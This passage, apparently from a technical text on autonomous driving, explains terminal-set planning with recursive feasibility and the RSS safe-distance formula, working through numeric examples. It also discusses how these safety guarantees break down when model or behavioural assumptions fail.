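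Jiang and colleagues report that, in simulation and in a real car, their policy reached its goal more often than the baselines, steered more smoothly and kept larger safety margins. So the safety limit did not reduce progress in this task. But the policy controls only steering, at a fixed speed, so the results do not cover the choice between driving on and waiting. The method also applies discounting twice, in the reachability value and in the sum of costs.

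### Plans that end with a way to stop

A planner can also handle distant danger without learning a value function, by rejecting every plan that does not end in a state from which the car can stop safely. Engineers call the set of these states a terminal set. If the car is in this set and brakes for one more step, it must remain in the set.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 140 metres from the broken-down lorry. It can brake at 6 m/s², and its planner looks only two seconds ahead. A plan to hold speed ends 80 metres from the lorry, and the car needs 75 metres to stop, so the planner accepts it. One second later, the car is 110 metres away. Holding speed for another two seconds would leave only 50 metres, so the planner rejects that plan. It can instead keep the remaining second of the old plan and add one second of braking. This new plan ends 53 metres from the lorry at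 24 metres per second, and the car needs 48 metres to stop from that speed. By repeating this step, the car stops 5 metres short of the lorry. Without the end condition, two-second planners hit the lorry in the earlier stopping example. The four-second plan that earned a perfect PDMS would fail the end condition because it ended 40 metres from the lorry at full speed.

The same argument works for any such planner, by induction:

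1. At the start, the planner has a plan that avoids collisions and ends in the terminal set.
2. Suppose it has such a plan at some step. The car carries out the first action.
3. The rest of the plan is still free of collisions. Adding one step of braking keeps its end in the terminal set.
4. The planner therefore has an acceptable plan at the next step too, and at every step after that.

This property is called recursive feasibility. The planner may find a better plan at any step, but it can always fall back on the old one. The safety guarantee does not depend on the plan's length and involves no discounting. The largest possible terminal set would contain every state with a reachability value of zero or more. The set of states from which the car can stop in its lane is smaller, because it leaves out states where the car can escape only by steering, but a planner can check it with a formula.

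### A safe following distance

Behind a moving lorry, the formula has to allow for the lorry braking. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the framework that supplied part of the risk penalty described earlier, uses the worst case within stated bounds. The safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front and ρ is the reaction time. The car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The vehicle in front brakes by at most B. The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it reacts, the third is its stopping distance and the last is the stopping distance of the vehicle in front.

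Take a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 6 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the lorry. If the car drives at 30 metres per second and the lorry at 25, the safe distance is

15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 39.1 = 56 m

At 40 metres behind the lorry, the car is too close for its speed. If it slows to 25 metres per second, the required distance falls to 30 metres and the car's position is safe. The highest speed the rule allows at 40 metres is about 27 metres per second.

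Shi and colleagues build a similar rule into their lane-changing controller. The controller computes the highest safe speed every 0.1 seconds and requires a gap of 2 metres to remain after both vehicles have stopped. For a lane change, the rule must also hold for the vehicle behind in the new lane. For example, a car might pull out at 25 metres per second in front of a van doing 30. If the van's driver reacts after one second and both vehicles can brake at 6 m/s², the van must be at least 55 metres behind.

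In simulation, the controller had no crashes in training or testing, while some earlier learned controllers crashed in both even though their rewards included safety. It was also more efficient and comfortable than the baselines. A hard limit on gaps therefore does not have to make a car slower than other trained policies would.

### When the assumptions fail

The induction argument depends on an accurate model of the car. Suppose the planner assumes braking of 6 m/s², but the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on the wet road. A plan that ends 75 metres from the broken-down lorry at 30 m/s passes the test, but the car then hits the lorry at 17 m/s (62 km/h). Learned values can also be too optimistic. TAIL-Safe raised the success rate of a real robot arm from 20–25% to 100% in two tasks, but its simulation had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

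Constrained reinforcement learning can work without a model, but it has to estimate the crash rate from crashes that occur in training. If the limit is one crash per 100,000 lane changes and each training round contains 1,000, a policy exactly at the limit has no crash in 99% of rounds, and the multiplier that sets the crash penalty falls after each of them. When a crash does occur, the measured rate for that round is a hundred times the limit. Designers can instead limit more frequent events, such as short gaps, but these are only a proxy for crashes.

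RSS and terminal sets also assume bounds on what other road users do. If the lorry hits an obstacle and stops instantly, the car behind it at 25 metres per second needs a gap of 69 metres instead of 30. Another driver can also cut in and make a safe gap unsafe at once. Jiang and colleagues include worst-case disturbances in their reachability value, but these need bounds too, because almost no position on a busy motorway is safe if the vehicle in the next lane might swerve at any moment. Stopping is not always safe either, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is safe only if the drivers behind it stop.

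A planner can only check for obstacles it has detected, so to keep the guarantee when visibility is limited, it has to treat the edge of its view as a possible obstacle and be able to stop before it. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a car that sees 50 metres ahead, the range of LSTC's distance sensor, can drive at no more than 78 km/h. If a parked van cuts the view to 10 metres, the limit is 30 km/h. This limit assumes that anyone behind the van is standing still, so the car might not stop in time if a child ran out.

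Stricter assumptions protect against more of these cases, but they require longer gaps between cars, which reduces traffic flow. With the RSS values above, each lane could carry about 2,570 cars per hour if the cars are 5 metres long and travel at 25 m/s. If the rule assumes that each car may brake at only 4 m/s², the gap grows from 30 to 58 metres and the flow drops to about 1,420 cars per hour. In mixed traffic, other drivers would probably move into these gaps, and the automated car would have to fall back each time.

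A safety limit also doesn't rank the choices it allows. Staying behind the lorry and pulling out into a wide gap may both pass every test described here. To choose well between them, a policy still needs a reward that covers the whole manoeuvre or a good estimate of what follows.
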